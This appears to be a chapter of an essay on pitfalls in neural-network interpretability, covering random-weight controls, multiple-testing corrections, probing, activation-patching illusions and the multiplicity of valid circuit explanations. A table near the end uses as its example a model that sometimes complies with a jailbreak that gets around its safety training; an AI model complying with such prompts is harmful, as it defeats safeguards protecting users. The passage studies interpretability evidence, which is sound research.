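The legal-text neuron showed how top examples can hide what a neuron does at lower activations. In BERT, top examples also misled researchers about the highest activations, because the top examples from one text collection looked nothing like those from another. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several collections. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) took a similar approach. It used the Pile, a large collection made up of many smaller ones, and each set of top examples came from at least two of them. This makes the illusion less likely, but the paper notes that it could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text.

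### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A null model is a comparison case in which the claimed structure is absent, such as a network with random weights. If a method also finds the structure in the null model, finding it in a trained network is weak evidence that training produced it.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to an image classifier's decision. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back until no learned weights were left. A map that depends on what the network learned should change as this happens.

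Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, kept producing almost the same map. Two others, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed the test. Integrated Gradients maps looked right because they still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised many layers. But when the researchers included the signs, which mark whether each pixel counts for or against the decision, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately.

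In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images, so that a network could only memorise them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image. The researchers argued that if an explanation of a medical scan stays the same when the diagnoses are assigned at random, it doesn't explain the link between scan and diagnosis.

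They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model, and the two looked strikingly similar. People find an outline of a bird convincing because the photograph contains a bird, regardless of how the classifier used it.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders. They used the Pythia family of language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

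- the normal trained model
- a model with random weights throughout, matched to the trained weights in mean and variance
- a model with random weights except in its embeddings, the table that turns each token into its first list of numbers
- the model as it stood before training began
- a control in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of every token, so that nothing about the text survived

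For each SAE, they sampled 100 features, had a language model write the labels, and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The randomised versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and randomised versions was narrower in larger models.

Many of the features from the random networks respond to a single token. One fired on "Stark", whether in "Starkville" or "Tony Stark", but the labelling model labelled it as representing people or entities with authority over something. Another fired on "tasks". Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew in later layers, and some features responded to many different tokens and still had labels that predicted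 their activation well. The features from random networks stayed narrow. Training did make a difference, but it was not visible in the average score.

### What a random-weight control can show

Heap and colleagues offer a good defense of SAEs. A random network still receives real text, and it passes on much of the text's structure. Suppose that *z* is a list of features of the text, most of them zero, and that the network's input is *x* = *Dz*, where each column of the matrix *D* is the direction for one feature. A layer with random weights *W* turns this into *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. Only the directions of the features have changed, and the features are just as sparse, so an SAE that finds them has found real features of the text. Actual layers also include nonlinear steps, but small experiments suggested that random layers preserve this kind of structure and may sharpen it. Heap and colleagues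 leave open whether preserving or sharpening the structure explains their results.

According to this reply, the feature for "Stark" correctly describes a random network. I think that is right, but it doesn't justify the usual inference from a high score to the conclusion that the model learned to compute the feature.

A random-weight control can show that a result doesn't depend on training, but the trained model may still have the feature, because it also inherits structure from its input and may use it. Beating the control doesn't establish that a label is correct. If a neuron responds to legal language much more reliably than anything in a random network does, training probably shaped it, but the label "formal prose" might beat the control too.

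The outcome can also depend on the test data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports a version of the test that used images with several objects, only one of which determined the correct answer. Guided Backpropagation passed this version. Its maps highlighted the relevant object and looked different from those of a random network. It may have failed on ordinary photographs partly because the main object was the only thing to highlight.

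Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE. In one version, they fixed the dictionary directions at random values. In another, they let each direction move only a limited distance from its random starting point. In a third, they fixed the weights that decide which inputs activate each feature. The headline results, mostly for the language model Gemma 2 2B, were close:

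| Measure | SAE with random parts | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a model using the feature labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy of the best single feature at detecting a concept | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The version with limited movement produced the best reconstruction, but it was less random than it sounds. Its rule required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, which leaves room for a learned component of up to 0.6 of the direction's length. With the directions fully fixed, the share of variance reconstructed fell to 0.58. In the third version, only about 30% of features had labels that scored above 0.7. Fully trained SAEs are therefore clearly better than fully random ones on some measures. But a good score on the detection test is weak evidence that an SAE learned its directions, because even with the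 directions fixed, the best single feature sometimes matched the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs. They suggest that the size of the dictionary explains the detection result, since among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance.

### The dead salmon and the 500 false hits

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many small volumes of brain separately without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues (2025) retell the story in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* as a warning to their own field.

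Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 neurons for a link with legal language at the usual 5% error rate. Even if none of them has such a link, each has a 5% chance of passing, so about 500 will pass. The researcher can then publish the best 20, each with a statistic that looks convincing.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error rate by the number of tests. Each neuron must then pass at 0.05 / 10,000 = 0.000005. The expected number of false hits drops from 500 to 0.05, so the chance of even one is at most 5%. However, real but modest effects also fail this stricter test.

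The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. The researcher ranks the neurons from lowest to highest p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as strong if the neuron has no link with the concept. They then find the largest rank *k* whose p-value is at most 0.05 × *k* / 10,000, and accept every neuron up to that rank. This keeps the expected share of false hits among the accepted neurons to 5% or less.

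To compare the methods, suppose instead that 100 of the 10,000 neurons do carry the concept, that each has an effect four times as large as its standard error, and that the tests are independent. The expected results are:

| Method | Real hits, out of 100 | False hits | Share of hits that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 98 | 495 | 17% |
| Bonferroni | 29 | 0.05 | over 99% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 66 | 3.5 | 95% |

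Without a correction, five out of six neurons labeled "legal neurons" are false positives. Either correction solves this, and the choice depends on whether missing a real legal neuron or accepting a false one is worse. But the researcher has to count every test. Trying 50 concepts on the same neurons adds up to 500,000 tests, and if the researcher browses neurons until one looks interesting, the number of tests is unknown.

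### Interpretations as statistical estimates

A correction for multiple tests deals only with chance. Méloux and colleagues show what it leaves behind. They gave film reviews to BERT and trained probes on each layer to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin. They then did the same with 100 copies of BERT that had random weights, and calculated:

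p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (number of random networks + 1)

This test could not distinguish any layer of the trained model from the random networks, although the later layers showed an upward trend. This is probably because a random network still gives each word its own consistent representation, so a probe can learn that "awful" is a bad sign. The correlation with sentiment is real, and no correction for multiple tests would remove it, but the claim that BERT's training produced it fails this test.

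The same test can support an interpretation. When Méloux and colleagues probed for parts of speech, the middle layers of BERT beat the random networks. They also tested whether a small Pythia model represents where places are, by predicting latitude and longitude from place names. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and adding random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did better, and by the end of the model the difference from the random baseline was very clear. So the model seems to add some geographical structure, but much of what the probe detects was already in the embeddings.

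They argue from such cases that every interpretation is a statistical estimate, inferred from a limited sample of what the model does. Researchers should report it the way medical researchers report a drug's effect, with a margin of uncertainty and a comparison against specific alternatives. These alternatives include a network with random weights, a partly trained copy of the model, a copy with a single block randomised, and the same data with shuffled labels. Only twenty random networks are needed for a p-value just under 0.05, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

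One objection is that these failures belong to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. Méloux and colleagues answer that the fixes so far, such as random baselines and limits on probe complexity, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. They also concede that their approach isn't meant for exploratory work, which generates hypotheses rather than testing them. That exemption seems reasonable, since it would cover a researcher who reads the examples that most activate a neuron for ideas, but not one who then publishes a label based on them as a finding.

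Several incompatible explanations can also fit the same observations equally well, and more data of the same kind won't help choose between them. Méloux and colleagues consider this limit of statistics more serious than false hits. It is a failure of identifiability, the property that the evidence and stated assumptions single out one explanation.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

Even a real effect can be misleading if researchers report only its average. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 1 on 60 contracts, 0 on 40 court rulings, and close to zero on everything else. Its average activation on the 100 legal texts is 0.6, so "legal language" looks like a good label to someone who sees only the averages, but the label is wrong for the 40 court rulings.

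An informal research note, *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, describes two real cases. The first involved a standard test in which a model completes sentences like "John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a drink to". An SAE feature appeared to matter for the task as a whole, but when the researchers looked at individual sentences, they found it was involved only when the repeated name was the first of the two names mentioned, as "John" is here.

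In the second case, the average effect of steering on a set of questions about gun rights grew smoothly as the steering got stronger, but on a significant fraction of the questions, steering had the opposite of the intended effect. This is easy to miss in an average. For example, if steering makes the intended answer 20 percentage points more likely on 70 questions and 10 points less likely on the other 30, the average is still a gain of 11 points.

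The author recommends reporting the variance next to the average, which would show readers that examples differ but not why. Researchers could split the examples into subgroups to find out, but this brings back the problem of multiple tests. Someone who tries 20 arbitrary splits at a 5% error rate should expect one to look significant by chance. It is safer to choose the subgroups in advance or to confirm them on new examples.

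### Information the model doesn't use

A model may not use the information that a probe reads, even if the pattern holds across text collections and subgroups, it is stronger than in a random network, and the researchers have corrected for every test.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one version of the training data, they kept only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help the networks tell the answers apart. They compared these networks with others trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

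Probes read tense about equally well from networks trained on past-tense sentences and networks trained on ordinary ones. For one type of network, accuracy was 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training, where guessing would give 50%. Much of this accuracy came from the networks' pretrained word embeddings. When the researchers started from random embeddings instead, accuracy fell to about 63% but remained nearly the same for both kinds of training.

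Ravichander and colleagues also tried an artificial task with strings of letters, in which the answer depended only on the first letter of each string. They inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings. Probes could still detect the *c* well above chance, so the network had kept information that was irrelevant to its task. Smaller networks kept less of it. They conclude that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one, since a model can't use information it doesn't have, although a probe can also fail by missing information that is there.

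Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested more directly whether a model uses a property, by removing the property and checking whether the model got worse. They trained a linear probe to read the property from BERT's final layer, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Deleting any directions might hurt BERT's predictions, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

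BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal. The last two columns show its accuracy afterwards.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common answer | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
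| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes easily detected both parts of speech and phrase boundaries. Removing parts of speech seriously hurt the model's performance, but removing phrase boundaries had no harmful effect. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property hurt performance, although six is too few to estimate a correlation well.

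The evidence is weaker for the grammatical relations row. To remove these relations, the researchers had to delete 738 of the 768 dimensions, and deleting that many at random was nearly as harmful. The drop to 7.1% is therefore weak evidence about grammar in particular.

The result for phrase boundaries comes from tests in which BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7% before any information was removed. Removing information about where phrases end lowered it to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%, so BERT may make slight use of this information. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT processes phrase boundaries in earlier layers, in which case removing them from the final layer would be too late to affect its predictions.

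## If an intervention has the predicted effect, is the explanation established?

Deleting a property tests whether a model needs it. Replacing it with a different property is a stricter test, because researchers can predict what the model will output afterwards, and a prediction based on a wrong explanation of the model will usually fail.

### Replacing Texas with California

In Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for "Dallas" led to features for "Texas", which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

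This result rules out several weaker explanations. If the Texas features merely tended to be active in texts about Texas, replacing them would not have changed the answer. If the swap had only damaged the model, the model might have given a wrong answer, but probably not California's capital. And if the model had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, there would have been no intermediate step at which to insert California.

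However, the features belong to a substitute model. *Circuit Tracing* describes how researchers train a more interpretable network, a cross-layer transcoder, to approximate the original model's feed-forward layers. They put it in place of those layers to form a "replacement model", then trace the computation through the transcoder's features. The swap shows that these features correspond to something that controls the answer, but Claude's own computation may not divide into the same parts. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* supports the claim that the method can find interesting structure, but also reports hints that different substitutes may break a mechanism down differently.

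The swap also doesn't show that the two-step route is the only one, since a direct association between Dallas and Austin could work alongside it. The traces describe individual prompts, so a result about Dallas doesn't establish how Claude handles geography in general.

### Causal relevance and causal role

A part of a model is causally relevant to a behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the specific operation it performs, which is much harder to establish.

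Suppose a model is continuing a contract, and researchers ablate a neuron that they think represents legal text. The probability of the word "hereinafter" falls from 30% to 10%, so the neuron affects the model's wording. But the same drop could occur if the neuron represented formal prose in general, if it marked the start of a numbered clause, or if later layers worked badly without their usual input. The experiment on contracts doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Tests on other text could, because the explanations make different predictions there. For example, if the neuron represents formal prose, ablating it should also disrupt the wording of a diplomatic letter.

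The Texas swap is better evidence about a role than an ablation would be, because the state the researchers inserted determined which capital the model named.

### Self-repair

An ablation can also make an important part look unimportant, because later parts of the model can compensate for its removal. This is called self-repair. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites a demonstration by McGrath and colleagues of backup behaviour that is normally dormant and switches on after an ablation.

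An attention head might normally add 2 points to the score of the correct answer, while a backup head adds nothing. If researchers remove the first head and the backup then adds 1.5 points, the score drops by only 0.5. They might wrongly conclude that the first head contributes little. They could avoid this mistake by holding the later parts of the model at their original values when they remove the first head, or by removing both heads together.

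Ordinary redundancy has a similar effect. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that when other parts carry the same information, ablation can make a feature look dispensable even though the model uses it. An SAE may also split one concept across several features, so ablating only one of them will understate how much the concept matters. An ablation that has little effect is therefore weak evidence that a part is irrelevant, unless researchers have looked for backups.

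### Attention heads that passed three tests and failed a fourth

Researchers often combine several kinds of evidence before they assign a role to a part. In June 2026, Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined whether a common combination is enough. The study put attention heads through four tests:

1. **Necessity.** Set a head's output to zero and measure how far the log probability of the correct answer falls, compared with the damage to other kinds of task.
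2. **Decodability.** Train a simple probe to read from the head's activation which task the prompt poses.
3. **Reversal.** After zeroing the head, restore its original activation from the same prompt and measure how much of the damage this repairs.
4. **Transfer.** Copy the head's activation from a prompt that asks for one operation into a matched prompt that asks for another. If the activation carries "add", the model should now add where the prompt tells it to subtract.

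Quirke used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The tasks covered arithmetic, comparisons, digit properties, dates and clock times, with factual recall as a control. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task, Quirke used the first test to find a set of five heads whose removal selectively damaged that task. Probes on such sets identified the type of task with 76% to 93% accuracy.

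Clock times in Qwen looked promising. Zeroing the five heads lowered the log probability of the correct answer by 1.875, which divides the probability by about 6.5. The largest drop on any other task was 0.486, a factor of about 1.6. For the leading head, restoring the activation over the question tokens reversed 82% of the drop, compared with only 6% for the answer tokens. The head therefore seemed to matter while the model processed the question, as a head that selects the operation should.

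Quirke then copied the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, and the log probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209. The corresponding rise was 1.338 in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation in different surroundings. Despite its apparent success, the patch had transferred general context rather than anything specific to addition.

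Quirke's main table lists eight heads or sets of heads that passed the first three tests and whose contribution fell on the question side. All eight failed the transfer test. For three of them, the effect was too broad to count as a transfer of the operation. For the other five, the change in log probability was between −0.21 and +0.001.

To check whether the method could miss a real transfer, Quirke tried it on states known to be portable. The first was a function vector, a direction that represents a task and is computed by averaging over examples. Adding it to Qwen raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The second was in a tiny transformer that had learned addition and subtraction. In one of three training runs, the intervention raised the rate of switching to the inserted operation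 from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the strongest control. Neither check involved an attention head in a full-sized model with a competing instruction, so Quirke doesn't claim that portable states are absent. The full transfer test also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computing task, with 25 questions per task.

A head may help select the operation even if the transfer fails. If other heads also carry "subtract", their combined contribution could outweigh that of the head Quirke replaced. The failed transfer counts most heavily against inferring a claim such as "this head stores the operation" from success on the first three tests.

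### A patch that uses a route the model doesn't

Makelov and colleagues found the opposite problem, in which a patch succeeds at a place that the model doesn't use. It arises when researchers patch a direction in activation space and leave everything else in the activation unchanged. For a direction **v** of length 1, the formula is:

patched = base + [(source − base) · **v**] **v**

The part in square brackets is the distance between the two activations along **v**. The patch moves the base activation by that distance.

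Take a part of a model with two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂. The first tracks a concept but has no effect on the output. The second affects the output but stays at 0 on all normal inputs. The source activation is (1, 0), the base is (−1, 0), and a researcher patches along the diagonal, (1, 1)/√2:

- The difference between source and base is (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0).
- Its length along the diagonal is (2 × 1 + 0 × 1)/√2 = √2.
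- The patch therefore adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1).
- The result is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The intervention has now changed *x*₂, which is constant on normal inputs, to 1, and this changes the output. The difference between the two inputs came from *x*₁, which can't affect the output.

In the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, the third activation, *x*₃, carries the input to the output. An input of *x* produces the activations (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is 2*x*₂ + *x*₃, which equals *x* because *x*₂ is 0. The table shows the results of patching from an input of 1 into an input of −1.

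| Direction patched | Activations afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| *x*₁ | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| *x*₂ | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| *x*₃ | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Diagonal of *x*₁ and *x*₂ | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |

The last two patches produce the same output. We have to look at the activations to see that *x*₃, the number the network normally relies on, still has its old value after the diagonal patch.

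Lamsiyah and colleagues, in their October 2026 survey of SAEs, give a version that shows the danger for feature labels more clearly. One input produces the activations (2, 0, 1), another produces (0, 0, 0), and the output is *x*₂ + *x*₃. Patching the component along the diagonal of the first two coordinates from the first input into the second gives (1, 1, 0). This raises the output from 0 to 1, the same value the first input produces. An SAE feature that read this diagonal would be active on the first input and inactive on the second. Its label would fit both inputs and intervening on it would have the predicted effect, but the explanation would miss that the first input produces its output through *x*₃. The example is invented, and Lamsiyah and colleagues don't claim that trained SAEs generally fail in this way.

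Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 Small, using the test in which John and Mary go to a shop, John gives someone a drink, and the model must answer "Mary". The model relies on information about whether the repeated name, here John, came first or second. Earlier work had traced this signal to certain attention heads and found no significant contribution from the feed-forward sublayer in layer 8. That sublayer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neurons' activity can't affect the output, which leaves plenty of room for directions like *x*₁.

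They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching it has the desired effect on the model's answers. They ran it on this sublayer's neurons and, for comparison, on the residual stream just after it. The table shows the average reduction in the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% removes the preference, and a larger reduction means the model prefers the wrong name.

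| What they patched | Feed-forward neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

(For the residual stream, "disconnected" means the part that the three main attention heads for this task don't read.)

In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. In the feed-forward neurons, most of the effect depended on activity that can't influence the output, and patching all the neurons made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. If these neurons normally passed on the order of the names, patching all of them should have made the model less confident in that name. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the sublayer's weights with random ones.

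In a similar experiment on the larger GPT-2 XL, intervening along certain directions changed a fact, for example by making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Removing the disconnected part of these directions eliminated the effect. This may explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers where other evidence suggests that the model doesn't store it. If so, a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model stores the fact.

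### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard such cases as facts about how networks represent information, and think interpretability methods should discover these facts.

Their main technical objection is that removing the disconnected part can make even a correct direction look like an illusion. In the toy network, the correct direction is *x*₃, or (0, 0, 1), and the part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this part alone moves the output from −1 to only −0.6, while patching with the full direction moves it to 1.

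The calculation depends on leaving the vector short. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output moves all the way to 1 and *x*₃ passes. But the diagonal then passes too, because only one direction in this network affects the output. With the short vectors, the diagonal does better than *x*₃, keeping 40% of its effect while *x*₃ keeps 20%. So I think Wu and colleagues are right that this test can't identify the correct direction here, though for a somewhat different reason than theirs.

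Makelov and colleagues also concede that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, since rotating its hidden layer gives the diagonal the same role as *x*₃. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix different components, such as feed-forward neurons and the residual stream. Their argument therefore depends on the GPT-2 experiments.

Wu and colleagues consider those experiments weak. Patching the feed-forward direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream. They interpret the 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They add that the percentages in the table can mislead. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference for it has shrunk by about 50%, but the model still chooses the correct name.

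That example, however, involves a near-tie. In the actual experiment, the model favoured the correct name by about 33 to 1 on average, and reducing that preference by 46.7% would leave odds of about 6.5 to 1, a substantial drop even though it rarely changes the answer. Makelov and colleagues point out that several parts often share a signal, and three parts with effects this large would be enough to change the answer.

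The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the direction may do nothing more general than return the answer from the source prompt. Wu and colleagues say that researchers should train on many examples and test on others. The experiment on names met this standard, because its test sentences used different names, objects and templates from the training sentences.

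When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on names, they obtained similar results, with a success rate of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the feed-forward neurons. The two groups thus largely agree about where the signal is but disagree about what a successful patch means. On both views, changing this direction can change the answer. But the patch doesn't show that these neurons normally pass on the order of the names, and the result for the whole activation counts against that claim. The warning from Makelov and colleagues therefore matters for claims about what the neurons normally do, whether or not "illusion" is the right word.

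### One network, thousands of explanations

More than one explanation may pass every intervention test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this possibility in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler steps. One algorithm checks whether *A* or *B* is 1 and whether they are not both 1, and outputs 1 if both conditions hold. Another checks for "*A* but not *B*" and "*B* but not *A*", and outputs 1 if either holds. The two algorithms always give the same output, but they reach it through different steps. When both inputs are 1, for example, the intermediate results are 1 and 0 in the first algorithm, and 0 and 0 in the second.

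Méloux and colleagues looked for groups of neurons that could stand for these intermediate results. They counted a match as perfect only if swapping the neurons' activations always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. A researcher who tested either account with these interventions would have seen every prediction come true.

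They also worked in the other direction, finding circuits first and then interpreting them. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, there were 535.8 consistent ways to assign logical operations to a circuit's neurons, for a total of more than 45,000 interpretations.

When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match between an algorithm and groups of neurons.

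These results probably overstate the problem for language models. XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from some added noise, so the data rule out few explanations. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations as they increased the number of logical operations a network learned at once from one to four. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Nobody can count the circuits in a large language model this way, and Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

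Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a related problem. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that more than one dictionary can reconstruct activations well, especially when concepts are correlated or nested. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs of different sizes on the same model and found that the larger ones contained features with information the smaller ones had missed. When they trained another SAE on the dictionary directions, an "Einstein" feature split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". It is therefore not obvious that either dictionary contains the features the model uses.

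Small choices in how an SAE is set up can greatly affect how many of the true features it finds. In an experiment reported by Lamsiyah and colleagues, on artificial data with 128 known features, one kind of SAE recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 features at a time, but only 23.4% when it could use 50. Researchers have no list of true features for a real language model, so they wouldn't know which setting had worked.

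An intervention can also succeed because the mapping between the network and the algorithm is too flexible. Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers allow arbitrarily complicated mappings, they can match any network to any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. They also perfectly matched an algorithm for the task with names to language models with random weights, which can't do the task. In such a case the structure comes from the mapping, and we learn little about the network from the successful interventions.

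### Can levels or simplicity settle the choice?

Pluralists such as Williams and colleagues would reply that different explanations can be correct at different levels. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but they designed their study to compare competing explanations of the same behaviour at the same level. Those explanations differ on the intermediate steps or on which neurons carry them out.

A unique explanation may be too much to ask. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which assume different underlying entities but make identical predictions. If researchers only want to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets them do so may be good enough. But explanations that make the same predictions on every tested input can differ on new ones, which matter to developers who use interpretability for safety.

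Another reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they question whether an explanation should be rejected for involving one more neuron than its rival. I think simplicity is more useful than this suggests. It can rule out circuits that contain idle neurons, and limiting the complexity of the mapping blocks the construction used by Sutter and colleagues. But preferring simplicity only reduces the number of candidate explanations, and it assumes that the network itself works in a simple way.

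Méloux and colleagues also suggest stricter tests. One could require an explanation to account for every part of the network, including a causal reason for leaving out the parts it ignores. Makelov and colleagues' comparison with the whole activation is a modest example of a stricter test, since it revealed a mismatch that the successful patch had hidden.

### What observation, intervention and counterfactual evidence support

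In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to match claims about models to evidence. Its three levels are associations in observed data, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one level doesn't by itself support a claim at a higher level.

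The running example is a model that refuses harmful requests but sometimes complies with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around its safety training.

| Evidence | Question | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Do certain activations go together with refusals? | A probe can read refusal from this layer. | This layer computes refusal. |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer affects refusal under the tested conditions. | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks. |
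| Counterfactual | For this successful jailbreak, what change would have led to a refusal? | In this run, that change would have caused a refusal. | The same change would work on other prompts. |

The second and third levels are easy to confuse. The steering experiment on questions about gun rights showed that an average can hide opposite effects on individual prompts, so we can't infer from a rise in refusals what would have happened on a given prompt.

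Researchers can run the same prompt through a neural network with and without a chosen edit. A medical trial cannot do the equivalent, because a patient cannot be both treated and untreated at the same time. Comparing the two runs establishes what the edit does on that prompt. It is much harder to establish a counterfactual about a concept, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. Researchers would need to know which change in the activations amounts to that recognition and to nothing else. Joshi and colleagues argue that such claims require a structural model, which specifies the variables involved and what stays fixed when one of them changes.

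Evidence at the right level isn't enough to establish an explanation either. The XOR experiments used interventions throughout, and several explanations still fit the results. Joshi and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which explanations they can't distinguish with their evidence.

A successful patch shows that changing certain parts of a model is sufficient to shift its output. Calling those parts "the mechanism" also implies that they are necessary and that no other parts could do the same job. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing both whether restoring the parts brings a behaviour back and whether disrupting them takes it away. The second test can come out negative even when the parts matter, because other parts may compensate for the disruption (self-repair). Similarly, researchers can use a steering direction to make a model more polite, but the direction may mix several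 concepts or work through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take roughly half of the claims as stronger than the evidence supported. Some papers, for instance, used the word "encodes" to describe patching results. Joshi and colleagues judged a claim's strength largely by its verbs, so part of the gap between claims and evidence may reflect habits of wording rather than mistaken beliefs.

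By these standards, the Texas experiment supports the claim that swapping these features on the Dallas prompt changes the answer from Austin to Sacramento. To argue that Claude has a general representation of the state under discussion, researchers would need to make the same swap on other prompts, such as questions about a state's governor or largest city. They would also need to check that features from a different substitute model lead to the same explanation.

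## Are most neurons in language models understandable, as claimed in October 2026?

The Texas features in the Dallas experiment belonged to a substitute network. Researchers train such substitutes largely because they believe a language model's own neurons respond to too many unrelated things to be understood. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenged this belief. Cammarata, who now works at the AI company Goodfire, had started the OpenAI project that labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL. He had also helped find the circuit that researchers used to introduce the idea of superposition, and he now thinks he and his colleagues misinterpreted that circuit.

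### A working hypothesis with a number attached

Cammarata calls the piece an "informal research essay and working hypothesis". Its best-known figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

- About 90% of neuron poles do mainly one job, though many also respond to a few related things.
- In about 7%, there is a second job that is related to the first.
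- Roughly 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

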